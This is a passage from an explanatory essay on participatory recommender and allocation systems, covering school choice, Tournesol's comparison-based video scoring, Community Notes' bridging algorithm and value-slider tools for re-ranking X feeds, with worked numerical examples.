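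People affected by the decision can help design the form. Robertson and colleagues cite a study of how conferences select student volunteers, in which a participant suggested giving priority to students who need visas and pointed out that organisers who had never needed a visa might not think of it. But participants disagreed about almost every factor, with some calling it very important and others wanting it left out.

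Working out a preference and entering it takes **effort**. A single parent in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to choose a school and apply. School tours often took place during working hours, and until recently San Francisco families had to hand in their lists in person. The system counted everyone's list the same way, but parents with more time and better contacts could make a more informed one.

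**Collectivism** is the extent to which individual preferences can achieve shared goals. Most parents knew the system was meant to promote integration, and many supported this in principle. But the form only let them state what they wanted for their own child. One Oakland parent asked why anyone should have to send a child to a school that other parents refuse for theirs.

Improving one of these properties can worsen another. A form with questions about more needs, or about goals for the whole city, takes longer to complete. Giving each family a short menu of schools reduces the work, and a district can compose the menus so that each school attracts a mixed intake. At the extreme, a menu with one school requires no effort from families but gives them no choice. Personal help lets families use a more detailed form, but the district has to pay for that help.

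Districts can also change what the algorithm does with the answers. Robertson and colleagues suggest raising the priority of groups that are under-represented at a school, then lowering it as the intake approaches a target. The fairness agents designed for Kiva work similarly. Robertson and colleagues want communities to set such targets through discussion, because people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a voice. They warn that having a voice can also make people accept unfair decisions. So the algorithm was not necessarily fair just because WeBuildAI's participants said that being included made it seem fairer.

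San Francisco's latest school assignment decision shows how hard it is to involve people in setting goals. In October 2026, the school board voted 5–2 to move towards assigning elementary pupils to a school near home from 2028, with applications only for specialised options such as language immersion. This is close to offering families a menu with one school. In an earlier district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 48% said this plan would meet their needs, while 72% said the same of an alternative that let families apply to any school with free places (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*).

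Supporters on the board argued that choice favours families with the time and resources to use it. Parents objected that less choice could hurt lower-income families. The survey alone can't settle this, because if people with more time are also more likely to answer surveys, the 72% is biased in the same way as the ranked lists. Neighbourhood assignment can also produce segregated schools in a city with segregated neighbourhoods. The district has promised to invest in all its schools, but many families doubt the overhaul will work, as Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*.

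### Asking people what to optimise

If the objective is the problem, participants could help choose it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, worked out a mathematical model of this. Normally, a designer decides to maximise the sum of everyone's benefits, and participants report only how much they value each item. In this model, participants also report how much they dislike inequality, and the software maximises the sum of these values:

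person's value = own benefit − α × others' lead over them − β × their lead over others

Both leads are averages over all the other people. A high α means that someone minds being behind, and a high β means that they mind being ahead.

For example, suppose the heads of two schools have to divide the working weeks of two visiting teachers. They report these benefits from a full week:

| | North School | South School |
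|---|---|---|
| Music teacher | 10 | 6 |
| Science teacher | 10 | 9 |

Both heads set α and β at 0.1, so when North is ahead, each point of the gap lowers each head's utility by 0.1, or 0.2 in total.

| Allocation | North | South | Sum of benefits | Sum − 0.2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teachers to North | 20 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Music to North, science to South | 10 | 9 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Science to North, music to South | 10 | 6 | 16 | 15.2 |

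The usual objective sends both teachers to North. The participants' objective sends the science teacher to South, and splitting either teacher's week would not improve on this. The sum of benefits falls by 1, but the participants' measure rises by 2.8. The weight in this objective comes from the people affected, whereas the operator picked the weight of 0.2 in the clickbait formula.

The participants' measure can't fall, because the software picks the allocation that maximises it, so the loss in the ordinary sum is more informative. With a combined weight of 0.2, two people can never lose more than a third of that sum, whatever the items are. Shirali and colleagues proved that the largest possible loss grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and, as a share of the total, does not grow with the number of people. Earlier research had shown that strict fairness rules can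 eliminate almost the whole sum when there are many people. The comparison somewhat favours participation, since the model assumes that people dislike inequality only mildly.

Individuals can still lose a great deal. North's benefit halves in the example, and in the worst case with 100 people, one person can get about a hundredth of what they would have had. The people who lose need not have agreed to it, because the combined weight and the allocation would be the same if North's head set β at 0 and South's head set α at 0.2.

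People can also exaggerate. If South's head claimed an α of 0.2 while North's β stayed at 0.1, South would get a sixteenth of the music teacher's week as well. Shirali and colleagues discuss limiting manipulation through payments and a cap on reported inequality aversion, but a public school system could hardly charge families for places.

The model lets people state more than what they want for themselves, but it does not correct for unequal options. In the city with Hill and Valley schools, if all the families reported the same benefit from their first choice, the software would detect no inequality to reduce. The framework could include a mixed intake as another objective, but someone would have to propose it. The work is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether people can put a meaningful number on their dislike of inequality.

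### What applies to recommenders

The objection about scarce places mostly does not apply to the people who receive recommendations, because one user's choice of videos doesn't limit what anyone else can watch. Mistakes are also easier to correct, since a user can change a setting the next day but a child may stay at a school for years.

Attention is scarce for providers, just as school places are for families, so a recommender can satisfy every listener and still leave a new provider without an audience. Listeners' tastes also depend on what their friends play and what the recommender has already shown them, much as parents' rankings depended on other parents. In one respect, providers such as Kiva's borrowers are worse off than the San Francisco families, who could submit a list of preferences.

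The limits of the form apply to users as well as providers. Someone whose language has few good posts can't ask for better ones by reordering those that exist. The effort of stating preferences matters less when those preferences affect only a person's own feed, because someone who never opens the settings still gets recommendations. It matters much more if participants' answers determine everyone's ranking, because people with little spare time then get a ranking based on other people's choices.

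Shared goals remain hard to achieve even when each user has a separate feed. Suppose a platform lets everyone choose how many political insults to see. Most people might choose to see fewer, but if the most hostile users did not, hostility between the parties might hardly fall, even though everyone had the feed they asked for.

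## Tournesol and Community Notes: crowd judgements as the ranking signal

Tournesol and Community Notes ask volunteers to judge what a whole audience should see, rather than only what appears in their own feeds. Tournesol, run by a Swiss non-profit association, recommends YouTube videos according to how volunteers compare them. Community Notes, on X, adds a short correction or explanation below a post once enough volunteers with differing views have rated it helpful. Both have been running for years, unlike most of the projects described so far. Almost anyone can join, including people who want to rig the result, which was not a problem for the Pittsburgh food project with its 23 known participants.

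### Comparing videos on Tournesol

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL who makes science videos for YouTube, built Tournesol with friends in their spare time. He told VentureBeat that recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns had worried him (*Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*). YouTube is not involved in the project. People can see the recommendations on Tournesol's website or install a browser extension that adds them to YouTube's home page.

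A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the better one. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which 0 meant the left-hand video was far better, 100 meant the right-hand one was far better, and 50 meant they were equal. The main question is which video "should be largely recommended". Contributors therefore judge what other people should see, which may differ from what they enjoyed themselves.

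Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, importance, clarity, entertainment, suitability for lay people, and diversity and inclusion. Another is "resilience to backfiring risks", meaning that a video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers because few will misunderstand it. Contributors can skip any criterion or say how confident they are.

In May 2021, Tournesol had over 50 videos that no other video beat on all ten criteria. Their order therefore depended on how much each criterion counted, and Tournesol lets users set those weights for their own recommendations. Some criteria overlapped; for example, videos that scored well for clarity also tended to score well for reliability. Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to go by a criterion's name without reading its definition, so a "reliability" score reflects what volunteers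 take the word to mean.

The team chose comparisons over star ratings because people use stars differently. If strict mathematicians review maths videos and lenient viewers review everything else, a careful maths lecture can get a lower reliability score than a sloppy history video. A comparison reduces this problem because the same person judges both videos.

Comparisons take more effort, though, since a contributor has to keep two videos in mind. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the Tournesol association, proposes collecting both comparisons and ratings of single videos. Anyone can quickly rate a climate-denial video as harmful, but choosing between two good explanations of climate change takes thought. The paper's model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so both kinds of answer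 contribute to one score. In simulations with a fixed budget, combining the two methods beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the software chose which of them to compare.

### From comparisons to a shared score

The Pittsburgh project used comparisons to learn how much people cared about factors such as poverty and distance. Tournesol uses them to learn a score for each video directly. In 2021, its software looked for the scores that made the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

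loss = Σ ln(1 + exp(r × (θₙᵥ − θₙ𝓌))) + λ Σ aₙᵥ |θₙᵥ − ρᵥ| + νλ Σ ρᵥ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | A contributor |
| v and w | The left-hand and right-hand videos in a comparison |
| r | The slider position, rescaled to run from −1 (left far better) to 1 (right far better) |
| θₙᵥ | Contributor n's personal score for video v |
| ρᵥ | The global score of video v |
| aₙᵥ | Contributor n's influence on video v, which grows with the number of times n has compared it |
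| λ | How strongly personal and global scores pull on each other (set to 1) |
| ν | How strongly global scores are pulled towards zero (set to 1) |

The term with the logarithm is a sum over all comparisons that measures how badly the personal scores fit them. Suppose a contributor moves the slider all the way to the right, so that r is 1. If the left-hand video has a score of 0 and the right-hand video has a score of 2, this comparison adds 0.13 to the loss, compared with 2.13 if the scores are swapped. Minimising the loss therefore favours a higher score for the right-hand video.

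The term with λ and the absolute value ties each contributor's personal score for a video to its global score. A contributor who has compared a video three times has half the maximum influence on it, and one who has compared it nine times has 75%. The remaining term pulls global scores towards zero, so a video needs support from several people to score highly.

Under this formula, saying that two videos were equally good had no effect, because leaving the slider in the middle set r to 0 and made the logarithm the same for any pair of scores. Tournesol later adopted a formula in which such an answer draws the two scores together.

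The absolute value in the formula limits how far one extreme contributor can move the global score. Suppose five people's scores for a video are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 100. The mean is 22 and the median is 3. If the 100 becomes 1,000, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 3. Squared distances would produce the mean, because each person's pull on the result grows with their distance from it. With absolute distances, people with the same influence pull equally hard however far they are from the result, and the global score approaches the median as the number of contributors grows.

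But a median does not protect against fake accounts. If the enthusiast opens four more accounts and scores the video 100 from each, five of the nine scores are 100, so the median is 100. Tournesol also needs to limit how much say each account has.

### Who gets a vote

Since September 2023, Tournesol has calculated its scores with a six-step procedure that Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe. It starts with trust. An email address at an organisation such as the World Health Organization earns trust, because outsiders can't easily create hundreds of them. A Gmail address doesn't. This rule would exclude most people, so contributors can also vouch that somebody else is a real person with only one active account. Each person they vouch for receives

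0.8 × the voucher's trust ÷ (5 + the number of people the voucher vouches for)

A contributor with the maximum trust of 1 who vouches for three people gives each of them 0.1. If she vouches for 1,000 fake accounts instead, each gets about 0.0008, and together they get just under 0.8. The fake accounts can vouch for one another, but at least a fifth of the trust disappears at every step, so all her vouching can create at most 4 units of trust in total. The 5 in the formula encourages vouching, because without it a second vouch would halve what the first person received.

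The software then turns trust into voting rights for each video. Tournesol's users wanted untrusted contributors to have some say, so these contributors share a limited number of extra votes. The limit is 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If 20 fully trusted people and 100 untrusted ones rate a video, the untrusted group gets 4 votes, or 0.04 each. If 1,000 untrusted accounts rate it instead, they still share only 4 votes.

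On Tournesol, a private judgement counts for half as much as a public one. Privacy protects people who recommend videos criticising their employer or government, but outsiders can't check private judgements for signs of manipulation.

### From personal scores to a recommendation

The software then calculates each contributor's personal scores and puts them on a common scale. Suppose Ana compares only excellent lectures, while Boris compares lectures with spam. The lecture at the bottom of Ana's list might be at the top of Boris's. To correct for this, the software stretches and shifts their scores until they roughly match on the videos both have compared. It uses up to 100 of the most active contributors with sufficient trust as a reference for everyone else.

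Tournesol also adjusts its scores because people mostly rate videos they like. Without this adjustment, an average video on Tournesol would score the same as one that nobody had rated. Tournesol assumes that 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video, and moves the zero point accordingly.

To combine the scores, Solidago replaces the median with a value near the 20% mark, the level below which a fifth of the votes lie. Here is an invented example with five equal votes per video, leaving out the pull towards zero:

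| Video | Scores | Median | 20% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lecture | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Political speech | 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |

Ranking videos by the 20% mark instead of the median puts the lecture above the speech. Hoang and colleagues wanted to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that half the community loves and the other half hates. They tried different marks on 484 videos that had many comparisons. The videos that lost the most places were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat.

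Averaging people's weights can leave a minority with no influence, as the work on the Moral Machine showed. The 20% mark instead gives any group with more than a fifth of the votes something close to a veto. This keeps a majority from promoting whatever it likes, but it also puts a well-argued video about meat at a disadvantage against an uncontroversial one about black holes. The Tournesol team chose the 20% figure itself, and that choice affects the ranking as much as many of the volunteers' answers do.

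The last step converts the result into a displayed score between −100 and 100. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20. One full vote can move the raw score by at most 0.1, and a raw score of 0.2 is displayed as 19.6, so a video needs support from at least three people. Fake accounts can't get a video recommended on their own, because if no trusted contributor has rated it, the untrusted accounts share 2 votes, however many there are, and can raise its score only to 19.6.

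Protection against manipulation reduces accuracy somewhat. In simulations with 30 users, strict limits on each person's influence helped when many users were malicious, but looser limits recovered the true scores better when most were honest.

### A small and unusual crowd

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, later updated) reports that by August 2023, over 7,000 people had made 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos and were adding more than 2,000 comparisons a week. *Solidago* reports over 10,000 active users, 190,000 comparisons and 35,000 videos in September 2024. If both sets of figures were up to date, the pace had dropped to about 1,000 comparisons a week.

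Tournesol is still active but small. It updated its Firefox extension in May 2026, and the add-on store lists 1,968 users for it. These users see the recommendations, but many may never submit a comparison.

The average video appears in about eleven comparisons, which is not many for a system meant to detect fine differences in quality. In 2021, a few contributors supplied most of the comparisons. Hoang told VentureBeat that lack of data was by far the project's main limitation.

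The crowd probably doesn't resemble YouTube's audience either. The 2021 paper predicted that young men who are comfortable with technology would be over-represented, and in 2024 Hoang and colleagues wrote that they "suspect large biases" among contributors. One remedy they consider is to give more weight to members of under-represented groups, or to predict how people who don't take part would have voted. But this would reward anyone who falsely claimed to belong to such a group. Larger corrections also require more information about contributors, and Tournesol lets people join with little more than an email address.

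Tournesol is meant to change what people watch, and the 2024 paper lists measuring this effect as future work. It reports that several active users thought the new software interpreted their comparisons better, though the team had not collected feedback systematically. Volunteers' judgements determine a live ranking, which none of the Kiva workshops achieved, but there is no evidence yet that the ranking changes what anyone watches.

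### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch and became available worldwide at the end of 2022. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (scored as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). By 2025, hundreds of thousands of people had signed up. New members start as raters and earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the notes' eventual outcomes often enough.

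Counting the ratings would turn notes into a contest between political camps. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied the pilot in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* and found that contributors judged posts from the other party more harshly, and rated notes by their political opponents as less helpful. X therefore tries to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. Its *Community Notes Guide* publishes the formula that predicts how a person will rate a note:

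predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is compared with other raters. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The rater is likely to favour the note if these have the same sign and reject it if the signs differ. The term iₙ is the note's general helpfulness after the software has allowed for everything else. A note normally appears publicly if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

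The software infers people's viewpoints from their ratings alone, placing those who tend to agree close together. In the United States, the resulting scale largely corresponds to political left and right.

This example uses two invented notes, with μ set to 0.30. All raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0) and fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1. The +1 camp contains 85% of the raters.

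| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Rating from the −1 camp | Rating from the +1 camp | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the official figures | 0.42 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Calls the politician a liar | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The insulting note has the higher average rating because most raters share its viewpoint. The software instead shows the note with the official figures, because it is the only one whose general helpfulness score exceeds 0.40.

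The software estimates all these numbers together, making its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings while penalizing large values. The penalty on general helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so if viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the note gets little credit for helpfulness. X now runs several variants of this model with additional checks, but they rest on the same idea, which researchers call bridging.

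### Do the notes work, and do they arrive in time?

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) found that Twitter users who saw notes chosen this way were significantly less likely to share the posts than users who did not see the notes. Most of the authors were Twitter employees, but outside researchers have since reached a similar conclusion.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a public note with a blend of posts that did not, chosen to match how the post had spread before its note appeared. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44% relative to the comparison posts.

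Over a post's whole life, though, notes reduced reposts by only about 12%. Together, the two figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the typical note appeared. Notes that took more than two days to appear had almost no effect. These delays also help explain why an earlier study of the programme's launch, cited by Hoang and colleagues, detected no overall drop in engagement with misleading posts, even though a note can work well on the post it appears under.

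Most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025), a research organisation, analysed 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. The share of English notes that did fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. The average delay before publication dropped from over 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025, which is still far too long for most posts. (A small number of very late notes can raise such an average a great deal, so a typical published note was faster.)

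A low share may be reasonable, because some proposed notes are wrong or badly written, several may compete for the same post, and others argue that a post needs no note. It is more worrying when accurate notes don't appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, found that users saw no note on 209 (74%) of 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. The group chose the posts itself, so 74% is not an estimate for the whole platform. But the result fits the design, because a rule that requires agreement will withhold notes most often on the subjects where people disagree most.

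Requiring broad agreement also gives manipulators an opening. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated raters in *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. It held back a substantial fraction of the helpful notes even without an attack, and a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes by voting against them. Real attackers would first have to build up a convincing record, and X looks for suspicious patterns, so an attack may be harder in practice. Still, blocking a note is easier than forcing one through, so the requirement protects better against false notes than against the suppression of true ones.

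In July 2025, X began letting outside developers submit AI-written notes to increase the supply. These notes appear only if human raters with differing viewpoints find them helpful. This could shorten the wait for a first draft, but notes must still wait for raters, who now have more to read.

### From notes to posts

Community Notes ranks explanations of posts and leaves the posts in the feed. The same mathematics could raise posts that people with opposing views like. X started testing this in June 2025 with a pilot that detected posts liked by people who usually disagree. Some Community Notes contributors saw a message on these posts and could say what they liked about them.

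The pilot does not seem to have changed the main feed. X's 2026 ranking code still scores posts by each reader's predicted reactions. A post that 90% of one camp will like can therefore go to the top of that camp's feeds, even if the other camp hates it.

The nearest evidence on how a feed built on agreement between the two sides would work comes from one ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It favoured posts likely to interest both parties' supporters, but language models picked those posts without any votes by users. A feed built on actual agreement would also face the delay that hampers Community Notes, because a new post has no ratings from either side. X could predict who will like a new post, but the feed would then be ranking it for its first readers by a classifier's guess about agreement.

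### What volunteers add to a classifier

| | Tournesol | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Which of two videos deserves a wider audience | Whether a note is helpful |
| Criteria | One main and nine optional | One main judgement, with reasons attached |
| Crowd | About 10,000 in 2024 | Hundreds of thousands |
| Protection against one-sided promotion | A score near the 20% mark | A separate number for viewpoint |
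| What the result decides | Which videos appear in Tournesol's own list | Which notes appear below posts on X |
| Measured effect | None so far | Fewer reposts once a note appears |

Tournesol asks contributors about things that clicks do not reveal, such as whether a video encourages better habits or might mislead some viewers. A company could hire people to answer the same questions and train ten classifiers on their labels. It would probably get more labels than Tournesol has, and perhaps a more representative group of people. Tournesol differs mainly in who controls the information. Its contributors choose which videos to judge, so they can draw attention to an obscure lecture that no company would have sent to a labeller. Anyone can also download the public comparisons and see how a different rule would have changed the scores.

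Community Notes keeps track of who agreed with whom, which the usual labelling process discards. When a company asks ten people whether a note is helpful and keeps only the majority's answer, seven votes from one camp produce the same label as seven votes spread across both camps. The bridging model preserves this difference, and a note's text alone isn't enough to fully determine whether opposing camps agree that it is helpful. Volunteers also know about events that happened this morning, while a classifier trained last month has no information about them.

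However, the model captures only the disagreements that dominate its data. In the earlier example, two of ten labellers recognised a slur. If those two belonged to opposite political camps, their objection would not match the main political scale, and the model would treat it largely as noise. A religious or linguistic minority spread evenly across left and right could be outvoted on every note that concerned it, because agreement across the main divide doesn't guarantee agreement across others.

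The designers, rather than the volunteers, chose the main criteria in both systems. Hoang and his colleagues chose Tournesol's ten, and Twitter's staff decided that notes should be "helpful" and that opposing camps should have to agree. Contributors have "power over" what other people see, since their answers determine a shared result, but the designers control the questions and the rule for counting the answers. Tournesol's contributors have had some influence on that rule, since the platform gave untrusted accounts a vote at its users' request.

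X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can find faults in the formula but cannot make the company fix them. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, X's owner Elon Musk wrote that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix this. The volunteers had no vote on what he would change.

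## Value sliders for social media feeds

Two research tools for X let each user re-rank their own feed with a list of sliders, one for each value, such as humour, tradition or equality. Each slider controls a value weight, a number that sets how much the ranking favours or suppresses posts expressing that value. Because users change only their own feeds, nobody has to choose a rule for combining their judgements, as somebody must for Tournesol and Community Notes, which produce one result for everybody.

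*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension with 78 values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sliders for 19 values from a single psychological theory. The two teams overlap, and both include researchers from the partisan animosity experiment on X, in which the researchers chose the value themselves.

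### From 145 published values to 78

Kolluri and colleagues combined six published lists to avoid committing to one theory of what matters in life. Three are general: Rokeach's survey of values, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three concern online platforms: Stray and colleagues' 2022 list for recommender systems, a classification of what Reddit users value in their communities, and another of how people on the Chinese network Weibo respond to posts from tourist boards.

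| Source | Values in the source | After filtering | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Stray and colleagues | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Reddit | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Hofstede | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

(The paper's main text gives 145 values at the start, although its breakdown by source adds up to 146.)

Two team members filtered the list by three criteria. A value had to concern the content of a post, which ruled out "control over your recommender". It had to be recognisable in a single post, which ruled out "diversity of content". And it could not depend too heavily on the individual reader, which ruled out "personal preferences".

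The Reddit list lost 20 of its 29 values, far more than any other list. Many of them describe a community, such as its size, and a classifier that reads one post at a time could not measure them. Of all the lists, this one also came most directly from a platform's users. Earlier researchers had asked 212 Reddit members to describe in their own words what they valued, and much of what those members described was left out.

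The remaining 111 values overlapped. To find the overlaps, the researchers collected about 480 posts from the feeds of each of 100 X users, had a language model label them, and calculated the correlation between each pair of values. If it was 0.6 or higher (1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together), they kept only one of the pair. For instance, they kept "cheerful" and dropped "happiness".

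This procedure finds values that occur together on X, which don't always mean the same thing. If most posts about courage were about soldiers, courage and national security could share a slider. Kolluri and colleagues accept that they may have merged values some people would keep apart, since a longer list is harder to use. Users took no part in the filtering or merging.

### From sliders to a ranking

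When somebody opens X, the extension collects about 70 posts from the "For You" feed, which X's own algorithm has put together. It sends each post to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, along with the definitions of the values the user has set. The model rates each value 0 if the post does not reflect it, 1 if the post reflects it weakly and 2 if the post reflects it strongly. The user's weights run from −1 to 1, and the ranking score is a weighted sum:

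score = sum over all values of (rating × weight)

Suppose a doctor posts an explanation of how to read a blood test, and a comedian posts a joke about winning an award. Two users, Nadia and Tom, have each set three sliders. The numbers are invented.

| Value | Doctor's post | Comedian's post | Nadia's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Humour | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
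| Sense of accomplishment | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For Nadia, the doctor's post scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the comedian's scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the comedian's post comes first. For Tom, the doctor's post scores 2 and the comedian's scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the doctor's post comes first. The ratings are the same for both users, but Nadia and Tom each choose their own weights, and neither's choice affects the other's ranking. In the clickbait formula, the operator chose the weight of 0.2 for everyone.

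A sum also rewards posts that express many values at once. If Tom gives a weight of 0.5 to five more values, a sentimental post that weakly reflects all five gets a score of 2.5 and now outranks the doctor's post, even though Tom still wants knowledge most. This problem is realistic because participants with access to all 78 values set weights for about half of them.

### What people did with 78 sliders

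Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people while they used the extension on their own feeds. Each began with one of the six lists, without knowing about the larger library, and then tried all 78 values. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library. They said it let them be more precise, and some found its additional values more concrete. But everyone tried the full library after they had learned how the sliders worked, so practice may explain some of the preference.

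The interviews give better evidence that a list can help people discover what they want. Many participants had no particular values in mind beforehand. One came across "obedient", thought of videos that celebrate traditional wives, and realised that she did not want them. Another saw a lot of political posts after first setting her sliders, worked out which settings might be responsible, and changed them. People seldom get this kind of feedback from the "not interested" buttons on ordinary platforms, and one participant complained that the buttons' effect does not last.

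The researchers then ran an experiment with 257 X users in the United States. They randomly assigned 44 to the full library and 213 to one of the six lists, and gave everyone ten minutes to adjust their feed. Even the least popular of the 78 values, "committing" (promising to take action), got a weight from 32% of those who could use it. Kolluri and colleagues take this as a sign that people need a large library. But the participants were paid to try out sliders, so they may have moved more of them than they would in everyday use.

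The designers also influenced which sliders people moved. New users of the full library first see five values, which the team picked by computer to represent the range of the collection. They then see ten suggestions similar to the ones they chose, which is in effect a small recommender system for values. All five opening values were among the eight that participants used most. "Collectivism" was one of the five, and 77% of participants gave it a weight, though probably few people would have thought of it unprompted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the opening selection may have affected the results.

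A weight also does not necessarily reveal what a person values. Among those with the full library, 39% turned "a world at peace" up and 41% turned it down. Many of the 41% probably did not want to read about war and diplomacy, even if they valued peace. Similarly, a participant in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues said she cared about nature but turned it down because she expected people on the platform to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. An operator that treated such weights as votes on what society should value would misread them.

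Participants who had only one list could say at the end which values were missing. Two researchers compared the 84 responses that named a missing value with the full library, and both found a counterpart for 55 of them (65%). For example, they matched one person's request for "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values" to equality, tolerance, "a world of beauty" and "imaginative". Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Counting only the matches both researchers found was cautious, but nobody asked the participants whether the matches were what they had meant.

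The other 29 responses are more informative about the library's limits. Some people wanted posts about building wealth, and others wanted values connected to identity, such as "queerness" and "ally-ship". The library combined six lists by experts and earlier researchers but still lacked these values, which users raised within minutes when asked one open question. Participants could not add them to the library. Kolluri and colleagues propose a "marketplace of values" in which users and communities would contribute their own, but they do not specify who would review the contributions.

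### Can a language model recognise a value?

The sliders depend on the model's ratings, which Kolluri and colleagues tested for 12 of the 78 values, using about 30 posts per value and five human raters per post. In 81.2% of cases, the model agreed with the raters' average about whether a value was present. Its accuracy ranged from 100% for "biological and physiological needs" to 68.8% for "restraint". The published figures imply that the raters found restraint in 22 of 32 posts, so a program that always answered "present" would have matched the model's accuracy for that value.

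On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's rating was 0.45 away from the raters' average, while a single rater was 0.61 away from the average of the other four. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report a similar advantage for their model, GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 6. So a language model can estimate the average rating better than a randomly chosen person can.

But a single user's opinion may be far from the average. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for the same 19 values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use. The average correlation between two people's rankings of the values in the same post was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between a person and GPT-4o without additional training, it was 0.17. This measure can understate agreement, because most values are absent from most posts and one small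 difference can shift many ranks, but the raters did read posts differently. For example, in a post warning of a solar storm, one person saw care for others in the decision to share the news, while another saw humility and a love of nature because the northern lights are beautiful.

The disagreement was partly systematic. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The problem also extends beyond Americans and X. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports that when two people each chose a Russian text's main value from a list of ten, they agreed on 62.4% of 1,000 texts.

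Two users who both set humility to 1 may therefore want different posts, and neither slider tool can distinguish between them. Epstein and colleagues developed a partial remedy. They first trained GPT-4o on posts whose raters largely agreed, which raised its agreement with individuals to 0.29. They then asked each person 25 questions about how strongly particular posts reflect particular values. Adjusting the predictions to fit the answers raised agreement to 0.33. People agreed with these personalised predictions more than they agreed with one another. Unlike a slider, the 25 questions give users some influence over what a value means in their own feed.

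A value's definition can also simply describe the wrong posts. Alexandria's library includes a value called "Spam, Reposts, Bots", taken from the Reddit research. The model receives the definition "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content", which, taken literally, fits complaints about bots better than posts by bots. Of the participants with the full library, 43% turned this value down, presumably to get rid of spam. The model also receives the value's name, so it may often apply the value as they intended. Users could read the definition in the extension but could not correct it.

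"Accuracy" has a related weakness. The paper's appendix lists it as an example of a value the team dropped because it requires outside fact-checking, yet it appears in the final 78. A model that sees only the post and its attachments can judge whether the post looks factual, but false posts may look more factual if they are worded confidently.

### Nineteen values in tension

Alexandria's list does not show which values compete with one another. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues wanted one that does, so they used the theory of basic human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which researchers have tested in many countries. It arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The values fall into four groups, listed here under the simplified names that participants saw:

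| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

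Here "conservation" means preserving order and custom, while the natural environment belongs to self-transcendence. (Pleasure, reputation and humility lie on the borders between groups.)

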